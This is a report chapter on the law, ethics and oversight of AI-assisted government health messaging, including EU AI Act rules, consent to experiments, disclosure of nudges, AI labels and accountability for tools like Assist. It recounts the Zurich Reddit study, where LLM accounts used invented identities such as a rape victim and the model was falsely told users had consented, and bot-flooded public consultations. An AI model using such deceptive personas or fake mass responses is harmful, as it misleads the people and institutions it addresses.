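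GAO cannot fine an agency, but an agency that spends money illegally has to report this to the president and Congress. The Justice Department reads the ban more narrowly than GAO does. In 2005 its lawyers advised that agencies could distribute purely informational video news reports without revealing their source. The federal ban does not cover state health departments that spend their own money.

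Federal rules on AI cover decisions more than persuasion. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to introduce safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI that chooses the wording of a flu text would rarely qualify, but AI that chooses who receives scarce care might. A second memorandum, from December 2025, sets standards of truthfulness and neutrality for the LLMs that agencies buy. It applies to the model's answers more than to what an agency then tells the public. The budget office replaced its previous rules on AI after only a year, so an agency should check which memorandum is in force before it starts a campaign.

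### The United Kingdom

Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not apply to a British agency that texts people in Britain. The UK's propriety rules for government communication require messages to be objective, explanatory, relevant to the government's responsibilities, free of party politics, and good value for money. The Civil Service Code forbids officials from deceiving or knowingly misleading the public.

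Under these rules, falsely claiming that a dose is reserved is improper whether or not it benefits anyone, so the UK does not have the EU's gap for the officials these rules cover. But the rules are mainly a matter of professional discipline, and a recipient cannot easily enforce them. They also exclude many health workers, because National Health Service staff are generally not civil servants.

Outside bodies sometimes intervene when a government campaign exaggerates. In 2010 the Advertising Standards Authority, the advertising industry's self-regulator, ruled against two government advertisements on climate change, despite the campaign's goal, because they had overstated the certainty of more extreme weather.

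The equality duty is more useful against unfair targeting. The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to consider how their decisions affect disabled people and people of different ages, races and sexes, among other groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken this duty because it had never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and the court did not need proof that the software was biased to reach this finding.

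By the same reasoning, a British health agency should check before launch which groups its model would send each text to, and whether any group would miss out. It cannot leave this to the supplier, who may refuse to share details of the system, as the supplier did in the police case. Debt and poverty are not protected characteristics, but they often correlate with disability or ethnicity, so the check should cover the third text too.

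UK data protection law still resembles the GDPR in most respects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the limits on automated decisions but keeps stricter ones for decisions that use health data.

### Enforcement

The legal tests have largely not been tried on AI persuasion. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported about a year later that no authority had announced any action under it. The German, American and British cases described above involve either government persuasion without AI or government AI that was not used to persuade.

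Enforcement has since widened. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the Commission's announcement that enforcement of the bans on manipulation and exploitation would begin on August 2, 2026, with responsibility shared among its AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The EU has also added bans to Article 5, in force since December 2, 2026, but these cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not persuasion (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

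Anyone who believes that a system breaks Article 5, including a person who received the text, can complain to the national authority. A public agency may face a smaller penalty than a company, or none, because each EU country decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies. The EU's own institutions face fines of up to €1.5 million.

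## Consent to experiments and disclosure to the public

A text message can be accurate and lawful even if the woman who reads it doesn't know that she is in an experiment, that the flu agency chose the wording to influence her, or that an AI system wrote it. The agency has to decide which of these things to tell her, and whether it needs her permission to include her in an experiment.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

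The Facebook experiment that Yeung criticized ran for one week in January 2012. The company hid some positive posts from some users' news feeds and some negative posts from others', without telling any of the nearly 700,000 people involved. The resulting paper, quoted in *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet*, appeared in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive and more negative posts themselves, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The changes amounted to at most about one word in a thousand.

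One author worked at Cornell University, whose ethics board decided it had nothing to review because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The US rules on research with human subjects did not apply to Facebook, a private company, so no outside board examined the plan before the experiment began. After a public outcry, the journal printed a statement of concern that participants had not given informed consent or had a chance to opt out.

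Scholars still disagree about the study. Some oppose such experiments, while others consider this one acceptable and want more of them. One argument in its favor is that Facebook already filtered everyone's feed every day, without consent and without finding out what this did to people.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has nearly 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts without telling anyone on the forum.

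*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the researchers' method. For each post, LLMs wrote sixteen possible replies, and another LLM compared them in pairs until one was left. A semi-automated account then posted that reply, usually after about 15 minutes. In one of three randomly assigned conditions, an LLM first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the LLMs writing the replies used this information to personalize them.

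The researchers analyzed 478 posts, leaving out those that users had deleted. Personalized AI replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic AI replies 17%, and replies from a model trained on the forum's past successes 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The comparison with humans is weak because people choose which posts to answer. The researchers did assign posts to the AI conditions at random, and comparing those conditions shows that inferring people's traits, the most intrusive part of the experiment, did not measurably increase persuasion.

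The accounts also used false identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counselor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers falsely told the model that users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content before it was posted, but let the invented identities through. An official who approves AI-written texts could make the same mistake if not told to check for false identities as well as false facts.

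The paper mentions approval by the university's ethics committee, but the committee had raised concerns. Ho (2025) reports that the committee reviewed a project of four studies on reducing political polarization, one of which involved chatbots on online forums. The committee warned that this study would be "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It recommended a better justification, more information for participants and compliance with the platform's rules. These recommendations were not legally binding, and Retraction Watch found that the researchers did not follow them.

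The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews. It also defended the project's value, called the risks minimal and refused to block publication, but the researchers decided not to publish.

Assessing the risk to each participant can miss much of an experiment's harm. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were debating other humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. A health agency depends on similar trust, so it should give its ethics reviewers the power to stop a trial, which the Zurich committee lacked.

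### Objections to comparing two acceptable options

Both of these experiments withheld information from the people in them, but many people also dislike experiments that involve no deception. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist who had defended the Facebook study, studied this with colleagues in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often considered it inappropriate to test two policies against each other, even when they would have accepted applying either one to everybody without a test.

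In one scenario presented to study participants, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of the steps that prevent infections, either by printing them on the doctors' badges or by hanging posters. Participants were more comfortable with either choice than with a randomized trial of which saves more lives. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that Meyer and colleagues called this the "A/B illusion".

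They see it as an illusion because an untested rollout is also an experiment, but one that nobody can learn from. Suppose the flu agency sends a new text to all 2 million adults, and the vaccination rate is half a percentage point lower than it would have been with the old one. The agency loses 10,000 vaccinations and never finds out. If it first sends the new text to a random 137,000 people, it loses about 685 vaccinations and can then go back to the old text.

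Rolling out an untested program is often politically easier than testing it. In *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, Norwegian government agencies reported that it was easier to launch a program of uncertain value on a large scale than to introduce it gradually and evaluate it. The article also cites surveys in which many people would rather give everyone the worse of two options than assign the options at random, though it notes that other researchers doubt whether such findings apply in every setting.

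*Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes a better objection to some trials, which is that randomization treats equal people unequally, since it is hard to justify giving money to only one of two equally poor households. In trials in Kenya and South Africa, some people who got no money considered the division unfair. A flu reminder is worth much less than a cash payment, but people still lose something when it is withheld. By the estimate used to plan the agency's trial, the 17,000 adults who get no text will have about 240 fewer vaccinations than if they had been sent one.

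A group that gets no reminder is harder to justify when the evidence that reminders work is stronger. The agency could text these adults after the first count at four weeks, which would leave most of them time to get a shot. But it could then no longer compare the groups at the end of the season to see whether the text had only made people get the shot earlier.

Meyer and colleagues' finding supports a test only if both options are already acceptable. Two accurate reminders meet this condition, but replies from an invented rape victim do not, because the forum would have rejected them with or without an experiment. Before a trial, an official can ask whether the agency would be willing to send either text to everyone and admit it publicly. If not, randomizing doesn't make the text acceptable.

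### The US exemption for public benefit programs

The Common Rule, the main US federal regulation on research with people, normally requires informed consent and approval by an ethics board. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. An agency that compares two letters only to decide which one to send may therefore not be doing research under this definition.

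The Common Rule exempts many research projects that federal agencies conduct or support to study or improve public benefit and service programs. The exemption covers studies of the procedures for getting a benefit and of possible changes to a program. The agency must put the project on a public list before the research begins. The reasoning is that an agency can lawfully change its program for everyone without asking each person, so it should also be able to find out whether the change works.

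A federal vaccination program could probably use this exemption to test its reminders. A state or city agency that acts without federal support is usually outside the Common Rule, though a university partner may insist on its own review. The exemption's weakness is that it depends on the kind of program and who runs it, and sets no explicit limit on risk, so a frightening text message and a plain one could both qualify. It lifts only the Common Rule's requirements, so privacy law still applies.

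Academic researchers can avoid asking for consent in other ways. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes a test of COVID-19 vaccination ads in six countries. The ethics board at the University of Texas at Austin exempted it, and the researchers did not seek consent because Meta ran the test and gave them only totals. This is a good response to privacy concerns, but it does not address whether the ads treated people fairly.

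### What the flu agency should ask permission for

Asking all 2 million adults for consent would ruin the trial. If 5% replied yes, the agency would have 100,000 participants, most of them probably keener on flu shots than other adults. The request would also remind everyone about the vaccine, including people assigned to get no reminder.

The agency can instead announce the trial on its website, in clinics and in the local press before it assigns anyone to a group. People who object can opt out and get the standard reminder. Because they leave before random assignment, their absence doesn't make the groups differ. Few people will read the announcement, so it is a weak substitute for consent, and the agency should rely on it only for low-risk tests.

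| What the agency wants to test | Ask each person first? | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two accurate reminders | No | Independent review, public notice, a way to opt out |
| A reminder against no reminder | No | The same, plus a written reason for withholding it |
| An interview or long conversation with an AI | Yes, at the start | A clear statement that it is an AI |
| Wording based on inferred anxiety or debt | Yes, though the agency should not need this test | Review by someone who can refuse it |
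| False claims or invented identities | Consent would not make this acceptable | Do not run the test |

Researchers sometimes have a good reason to mislead volunteers briefly in a study. For such studies, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches* recommends a website that the researchers control, where they can get consent or explain the deception afterward. An agency's real reminders are the wrong place for deception, because people need to be able to believe them.

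Reviewers may also misjudge what the public will object to. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* argues for involving participants in decisions about research ethics. The flu agency could show its plan to a panel of twenty residents, including some who have decided against the vaccine. The residents might well accept a test of two wordings but object to a group that gets no reminder, and the agency could still change that before the trial starts.

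### Telling people about a nudge

After the agency decides a nudge is acceptable, it can still choose whether to tell people about it. Yeung expected that a cafeteria sign explaining a nudge would weaken the nudge, and researchers have since run an experiment similar to her example.

Robin Cuypers's *Is a transparent nudge a better one?* (Behavioural Public Policy Blog, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which 1,916 people chose a dish from a menu. Most saw a menu that highlighted sustainable dishes by framing them, labeling them "chef's choice" and showing sustainability scores. Some of these people also saw one of four disclosures. The highlighting made people more likely to choose a sustainable dish and slightly lowered their sense of autonomy. None of the disclosures significantly changed either effect.

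The supplement to *Unpacking transparency in nudging* shows that the nudged group's loss of autonomy came from feeling manipulated, pressured or irritated. On questions about those feelings, the group scored about 0.19 points worse on a five-point scale than people with an ordinary menu. The two groups scored the same on questions about whether the choice matched their own goals and tastes.

The researchers also tested whether they could rule out a meaningful effect, setting the limit at 7.6 percentage points for the choice of dish and about 0.11 points for autonomy.

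| Disclosure | Meaningful effect on choice ruled out? | Meaningful effect on autonomy ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| "We use behavioural insights to influence your choice" | No | Yes |
| The same, with the goal of sustainable eating | No | No |
| The same, with an explanation of how the menu does it | Yes | Yes |
| Goal and explanation together | No | Yes |

The evidence that disclosure doesn't change people's choices is therefore weaker than four null results suggest. For the first and vaguest wording, the data are compatible with a change of up to about 12 points. Even a limit of 7.6 points is more than five times the whole effect the flu agency expects from its text, so this experiment can't show whether a disclosure would reduce vaccinations.

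Other studies have mostly found similar results. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behavior slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This difference disappeared in the studies that also had a group with no nudge, and corrections for publication bias gave conflicting results. Some disclosures also asked people to help the researchers, and that request may itself have affected behavior. Disclosure had no clear effect on how people felt about the nudge.

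About 88% of these effects concerned defaults, and only two came from field studies. Both of those were about food, and disclosure made almost no difference to them (0.02 standard deviations). This is evidence against Yeung's prediction in the kind of setting she had in mind, though it comes from very few studies.

*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews the individual experiments and finds a few in which disclosure weakened the nudge. In one, the default was to donate part of a 50-cent bonus to charity, and disclosing the default lowered the share of people who donated from 62% to 50%. In the review's one study on vaccination, disclosure made no difference, but the nudges had not raised people's intentions to get vaccinated to begin with.

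Michaelsen also offers a less reassuring explanation for the null results. Many people don't take in the disclosure, so it can hardly change what they do. In several experiments, about half of the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In another pair of studies, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without any disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out.

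Some experiments have found that disclosing a nudge leaves people's sense of autonomy unchanged, which is a problem for anyone who hopes disclosure will protect their autonomy. Michaelsen lists among these experiments *The influence of nudge transparency on the experience of autonomy*, in which Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder studied 905 people online. *Being transparent about personalization* (2025) reports the same result for personalized prompts toward healthier food. Disclosure can give an attentive person a chance to object, but it doesn't make an unfair nudge fair.

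The timing of disclosure seems to matter more than its wording. In two experiments in Michaelsen's review, people thought worse of whoever had nudged them when they learned about it only afterward. Telling people beforehand did not have this effect in the studies that tested it. The flu agency should disclose its methods from the start, because doing so will probably do little harm and a journalist may reveal them anyway.

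### When EU law requires an AI label

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required deployers to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to label text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) includes public health, environmental protection and public services among matters of public interest. It says that text informs the public if it conveys knowledge, opinions or facts. Even a short flu reminder with a date and an address meets this test.

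It is less certain that a text message counts as published. The Commission uses that word for text that a fairly large, indeterminate number of unrelated people can read, and excludes private correspondence. The same reminder sent to 2 million adults is much closer to a publication than to a letter, although the agency knows exactly who gets it. If an LLM writes a different message for each adult, only one person can read each message, and the agency could argue that it has published nothing. That would be odd, because nobody at the agency could check so many messages. Reading 2 million at 30 seconds each would take more than 16,000 hours. An agency that sends messages its staff haven't read should label them as AI-generated, whether or not they count as published.

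Most government campaigns will not need a label, because an official already approves what the government sends out. One of the Commission's examples of this exception is an AI-generated safety warning that a public official approves before the agency distributes it. A weather institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning without such a review has to label it.

For the review to count, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Correcting the spelling, having another AI system review the text or approving it at a glance is not enough. The agency must also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

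These conditions have practical consequences for the flu agency:

- If software picks one of six approved texts for each person, the exception still applies, because someone has reviewed all six.
- If an AI system rewrites a text in substance after the official has approved it, the exception no longer applies. In an automated loop, every new text needs its own review.
- If an LLM translates the reminder into six languages, someone who reads each language has to check the translation.

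The exception also covers only text. AI-generated images, audio and video that could pass as authentic need a label even after a careful review. According to the Commission, this includes depictions of people who do not exist but plausibly could. A video of an invented nurse recommending the flu shot would need a label, though a cartoon nurse probably would not. If people can reply to the reminder and a chatbot answers, another part of Article 50 requires the chatbot's provider to make sure they know they are dealing with an AI.

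A code of practice from June 2026 gives deployers one way to show that they comply. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories commit to suitable policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and to having someone hold editorial responsibility. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that signatories use an EU icon or an equivalent for content that does need a label.

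The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* states that signing is voluntary and adds no duties beyond those in the Act. The Commission and the EU countries' AI Board judged the code adequate in July. Reed Smith, another law firm, notes that signatories can expect more predictable enforcement, but that signing does not conclusively prove compliance. A written policy won't help much if an authority asks who checked a particular text, so the agency should be able to name the reviewer and produce the exact wording she approved.

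Violating Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The Commission's guidelines are not yet as settled as the Act. The Commission approved their content on July 20, 2026, but postponed formal adoption until translations into every EU language were ready (European Commission, 2026).

### Whether AI labels weaken a message

An agency that doesn't have to label its texts as AI-written may still want to, and would need to know how much a label would reduce their effect. The Zurich experiment suggests that people rarely realize on their own that an AI wrote what they are reading. Its researchers reported that no forum user had raised the suspicion that an AI wrote the comments posted from the researchers' accounts.

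In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some people that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that effect. The labels did not change how accurate people thought the messages were, either. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, so inattention is a less plausible explanation for this null result than for the null results on nudge disclosures.

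An earlier study, *Working With AI to Persuade* (2023), found another drawback to disclosure. Karinshak, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write messages in favor of COVID-19 vaccination, and people rated a selection of them as more effective than messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But people liked messages less when a label attributed them to an AI.

Both findings can be true, because someone may dislike the idea of an AI author and still accept the argument. Neither study measured whether anyone got vaccinated, and neither tested a label on a text from a person's own health agency. People may hold their health agency to a higher standard than an anonymous author in a survey.

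The flu agency could test this by adding a labeled version to its trial. Detecting a loss of half a percentage point would take groups about as large as those for comparing the AI and human texts. The label's wording would matter too. "AI-generated" could suggest that nobody had checked the text. If staff had checked it, "drafted with AI and checked by our staff" would be more informative.

### A disclosure for the flu text

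The agency has little room in a text message, so it can put the essentials in the reminder and the rest in a second message for those who want it. The reminder could read:

"From your regional health agency: Flu shots are free at the Elm Street clinic until December 20. Reply BOOK to make an appointment, STOP to end reminders, or WHY to learn how we use your data and how to object."

Anyone who replies WHY would get a fixed answer that an official has approved:

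"Our records show no flu shot for you this season. We want more people to get one, so we are testing which reminder works best. We chose yours at random. AI helped draft it, and our staff checked it. We will use vaccination records to compare the results. You can reply OUT to leave the test and still get our standard reminder and a free shot."

This covers all three questions and includes the AI's role, even though the human review exempts it from the EU's labeling requirement. The agency also has to honor replies of OUT. It should count them separately for each wording, because a wording that drives more people out of the trial would otherwise look better or worse than it is.

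The disclosure leaves out the other wordings because showing them to everyone would spoil the comparison. The agency can publish them with the results in the spring. The disclosure also leaves out the name of the AI model, which few recipients need and which belongs in a public register of AI tools. It doesn't explain why a particular phrase, such as the mention of a closing date, might work. That omission is acceptable only if the clinic really stops giving free shots on December 20.

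The most serious omission concerns the 17,000 adults who get no text. The agency will look up their vaccination records as part of the experiment, but it won't message them to say so. Only the public announcement can reach them before the trial, and many will miss it. Once the agency has finished counting vaccinations, it should write to them, explain why they got no reminder, and tell them where they can still get a shot if the season isn't over.

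## Assigning responsibility, keeping records and giving redress

A recipient who replies WHY to the flu agency's reminder learns that AI helped draft it and staff checked it. If the reminder turns out to be wrong, she will want to know who is responsible and how to get it put right. The UK government has published a detailed account of the tool its communicators use for such drafts. That account is a good test of how far openness about a tool can help her.

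### Assist and its public record

Assist is a chatbot for the officials who write the UK government's press releases, social media posts and campaigns. About 6,500 of them had access in October 2025, according to the tool's entry in a public register of algorithms (Cabinet Office, *Assist*). Users can type a request or start from one of more than 50 prepared prompts. Government Communications, the profession's central team, offers prompts for planning a campaign and for analyzing a behavior with the COM-B checklist.

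If the user switches retrieval on, Assist searches a library of seven documents, including a guide to changing behavior with COM-B, advice on accessible writing and the government's *Plan for Change*. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a commercial LLM from Anthropic, then writes the answer. An official can ask why people miss their flu shots and get a list of barriers and a draft text within minutes.

The Cabinet Office's record for Assist lists a senior responsible owner, the outside suppliers, the model, the contents of the library and the date of the data protection assessment, June 2024. Users are responsible for how they use Assist's output, and they may not use it for automated decisions. The entry for "Appeals and review" is "Not applicable".

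That entry is reasonable for a tool that makes no decisions about people. It is less helpful to someone who acts on a misleading message that began as an Assist draft. She can complain to the department that sent the message, but she can't find out from the record whether Assist was used in writing it.

The record can't show anything else about a particular campaign either, such as what officials asked for, how much of the draft they changed, who received the message or whether it worked. Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025) reports that over half of government communicators had used Assist by May 2025 and over 30% of users logged in weekly. That is roughly 1,000 people. If each of them drafts one public message a week, a single record covers about 50,000 messages a year.

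The government has taken care over Assist, its generative AI tool for communicators. Officials must complete a course on bias and invented facts before they get access, and are instructed to check every fact against official sources and treat the output as a first draft. According to Government Communications' *Supporting communicators with generative AI*, Assist passed all 14 points of an assessment against the government's standards for digital services, and its code is public. The team has also published a toolkit for finding risks that come from how people use AI, such as managers having no time to check its output.

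These measures probably improve the drafts, but they don't check what reaches the public. In the service assessment *Government Communications Service Assist (formerly called GCS Co-Pilot)* (2025), the panel treated officials as the users and judged whether Assist met their needs. It also suggested, as optional advice, that the team consider a permanent content designer, who could judge the quality of what Assist writes.

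### Who answers for a draft

Making the user responsible is sensible for a single press release, because she sees the draft, knows the subject and can correct it. It works less well when the error began elsewhere. Suppose a draft text message promises everyone a free flu shot, when only people over 65 qualify. The user missed the error, but the model may have taken it from an outdated document in the library, and the official who approved the message may have had two minutes to read it. If only the user is held responsible, she will correct her own message, but the outdated document will cause the same error in another department.

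The flu agency can assign responsibility for each problem to whoever is able to fix it. The team that runs the tool is responsible for the model, its standing instructions and the library. The drafter is responsible for checking each claim against the fact sheet. The official who approves the campaign is responsible for the decision to steer people at all, and for giving staff enough time to check.

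The agency is accountable to the public, even though a supplier may be obliged to provide it with a working product. In *Influence Policing*, Collier, Stewart and colleagues (2023) likewise argue that the police, rather than their contractors, must ultimately be responsible for the ethical and legal risks of police campaigns.

### Why rules about decisions miss mass persuasion

Assist's record follows the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for government departments in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record if a tool deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public. The policy is aimed at operational decisions about particular people, organizations or groups. The table applies the policy to the flu campaign, assuming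 that a central government body runs the campaign.

| Use of AI | Would the agency have to publish a record? |
|---|---|
| An LLM drafts texts that staff approve | Probably not; a tool that generates emails and reports is one of the policy's examples of what is out of scope |
| A model picks which of six texts each adult gets | Unclear, because the choice may not affect anyone enough |
| A model picks which patients a nurse calls | Yes, because it sets people's priority for a service |
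| A chatbot answers people's replies | Yes, because it deals directly with the public |

By these criteria, the Cabinet Office may not have had to publish a record for Assist at all. Departments can publish one voluntarily.

Other rules on government AI have a similar focus, including the EU's limits on automated decisions and the US safeguards for "high-impact" AI. This focus makes sense because someone wrongly refused a disability benefit may lose her home. She also knows about the refusal and has a strong reason to appeal.

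If a misleading text wastes ten minutes for each of 2 million adults, they lose more than 330,000 hours in total. But hardly anyone will file a complaint over ten minutes, especially when they haven't been refused anything. Most recipients also won't know that other people got different wording, or that a model chose theirs.

Even a recipient who complains can't show that the text changed what she did. If the text raises vaccination among 2 million adults from 30% to 31.4%, 628,000 of them get a shot, about 28,000 because of the text. The chance that any one vaccinated person went because of the text is therefore less than 5%. A trial can establish the effect on the population, but nobody can tell which people the text affected. A rule that requires an injured individual to prove her case will therefore almost never apply.

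Public criticism can sometimes serve the same purpose as an appeal. *Influence government* (Collier, Flynn and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the British vans that told illegal immigrants to go home. The vans targeted one group, but everyone on the street could see them, so journalists could report on them and people could object. But only the intended audience sees a targeted online advertisement. Critics of an anti-knife campaign aimed at young Black Londoners attacked its messages in chicken restaurants and overlooked its online advertisements.

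### Hidden targeting in UK government campaigns

Collier and colleagues have studied this kind of campaign more closely than anyone else in British public policy research. For their 2022 paper, they collected 154 public documents, including training materials, suppliers' websites and 30 campaigns. In one campaign, the Home Office used purchasing data to find people who had recently bought candles and sent them fire safety advertisements through their smart speakers.

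That sample was bound to favor campaigns that someone wanted to publicize. A later study, *Influence government, platform power and the patchwork profile* (Collier, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), used Meta's Ad Library, which contains details of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers found 15,325 advertisements from 363 UK public bodies. Some were aimed at fewer than a hundred people and others at more than a million.

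Much of this advertising was ordinary, such as news about a change to a service. But the 2023 report on policing describes invasive targeting of Muslim and Black communities and of refugees. Meta had removed many options for targeting people by religion or ethnicity, and some public bodies seem to have responded by using combinations of postcodes, languages and interests as substitutes. Each of these criteria may look harmless on its own, so a reviewer would have to see the whole combination.

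These studies predate the wide use of LLMs in campaigns, and Meta's data are incomplete, so the studies can't establish how common the practice is. They do show that public bodies can run narrowly targeted campaigns with little central oversight. Targeting is sometimes justified. Collier and colleagues accept that the state may have a duty to counter scams and extremist recruitment in the places where they spread. They also describe search advertisements that warned young people about illegal cyberattack services and appeared to stop the growth in purchases of such attacks in the UK.

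Horgan (2024) argues in *Influence Policing* that a targeted police message is an encounter with the police, often without the person's knowledge or direct consent, and deserves the same scrutiny as an encounter in the street. An agency that sends flu reminders is also using public authority on people who did not approach it, though few people would put a reminder in the same category as a police message.

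### Which kinds of oversight reach a campaign

Oversight of mass persuasion has to work without an injured person who comes forward, and it has to reach the campaign itself.

| Remedy | Does it depend on a complaint? | What it could do about the flu campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Register of tools | No | Reveal that the agency drafts with an LLM, but none of the texts |
| Register of campaigns | No | Let anyone see the texts and the targeting, if anyone looks |
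| Impact assessment | No | Identify groups that may lose out, if the agency is honest with itself |
| Independent review board | No | Refuse the text tuned to debt before it goes out |
| Audit | No | Compare what the agency sent with what officials approved |
| Legislative oversight | No | Question the goal and consider the total harm, but only for a few campaigns |
| Ombudsman | Usually | Get an apology or a remedy for one person |

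Registers of tools have advanced the furthest. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a page on the OECD's AI site, counts 125 records and reports that departments met their target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all the in-scope tools they had identified that March. Departments also have a financial reason to comply, because compliance is now a condition for government approval of digital spending, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). However, even a complete register of tools would not list campaigns.

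Collier and colleagues recommend a public register of every marketing campaign that the UK public sector pays for, including its content and targeting. The Ad Library is a partial substitute, but a company decides what goes into it, and it would not include text messages. Without a register, outsiders have to find this information themselves. *Sponsored by the State* (2025) draws on ten freedom of information requests, which produced 1,302 pages, to examine how the Dutch government contracts with online influencers. In Britain, many departments acknowledge using influencers, but Trendall (2025) reports in *TikTok and LADbible* that questions remain about who those influencers are and what they cost.

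The main objection to a campaign register is that some campaigns would fail if people could look up the targeting. That may be true of a counterterrorism campaign, but it isn't true of a flu campaign. An agency running a flu trial can withhold the texts it is comparing until the trial ends. The research supports a register because it shows how much is hidden now, but it does not test whether publication would have prevented the worst campaigns.

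Impact assessments happen before launch, when changes are easy to make. The GDPR requires one for large-scale use of health data, so the flu agency would need one to use its vaccination records. The assessment has to cover the campaign itself, because people assessing a general drafting tool can't anticipate that somebody will later combine its drafts with a list of people in debt.

A review board is better placed to refuse a bad idea. Police Scotland's central communications team has turned down unsuitable campaigns, and Collier and colleagues see this as an advantage over England's scattered arrangements. But these refusals depend on the judgment of a few experienced people, so the researchers recommend a formal process for reviewing each campaign's data, targeting, content and risks. The flu agency's board should include someone from outside the agency and see the list of recipients as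 well as the wording.

Collier and colleagues want the UK's data protection regulator to periodically review the profiles and targeting used in government campaigns. An auditor could pick 500 phone numbers at random and check which text each person got and why. If the agency had kept the records, this would reveal a use of debt data that no recipient could have noticed.

Legislatures can also act without an injured individual. Congress's auditors ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency's covert social media campaign without anyone having to prove that a post had misled them. A legislative committee can also ask whether a campaign's goal was right, which an auditor usually can't, but it might only have time to examine one campaign a year.

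Ombudsmen are the weakest remedy for influence that people don't notice, because they normally start from a complaint of injustice. Some can open inquiries on their own initiative, as the European Ombudsman can for EU institutions. Those who can't are still useful to a person who spots a false text and gets no answer from the agency.

The best combination for the flu agency is a review board that can stop the campaign and a public record that lets others check the board's work.

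### Public consultation and its weakness

An agency could also ask the public about its plans before it sends anything. An open online consultation lets critics raise problems nobody at the agency had thought of, but it is easy to flood with comments.

In October 2023, the UK government consulted on a "smokefree generation" and on vaping by young people. It received 118,756 responses, of which the health department identified 90,835 (76%) as fraudulent and sent by bots. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) summarizes the research by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore that revealed this. Nearly all the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, whereas four in five valid respondents supported them. If every respondent answered that question, counting the bots would have lowered apparent support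 to about 19%.

Bowthorpe (2026) reports in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* that the department excluded the flagged responses from its analysis. Maani and Gilmore could not verify the department's method or find out who was behind the responses, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026).

A simple script could have produced the responses that news reports attributed to AI bots. They contained only multiple-choice answers, and all but two answered just three questions. This pattern made them easy to recognize. An LLM could now write a different personal story for each of 90,000 invented citizens. Stricter filters would catch more fake responses but would also reject some real ones, since someone who cares only about vapes might well answer three questions and leave.

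The flu agency should use an open consultation to collect arguments, not as a vote. If someone points out that the texts give no option for people who can't read English, the agency can check whether that is true without knowing who wrote the response. To learn how many residents object to the campaign, the agency should write to a random sample of addresses. If the agency uses an LLM to summarize the consultation, the UK standard requires a public record of that tool, though the standard probably doesn't require one for the tool that drafts the texts.

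### Reviewing 2 million texts

An Assist user can check her draft because it is one message. If the flu agency has an LLM write a different text for every adult, reading them all at 30 seconds each would take about 16,700 hours. To finish within an eight-week campaign, the agency would need 52 people reading 40 hours a week.

It could have staff read a random sample instead. Suppose they read 3,000 texts and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all the texts is faulty, the chance of drawing 3,000 good ones is:

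(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

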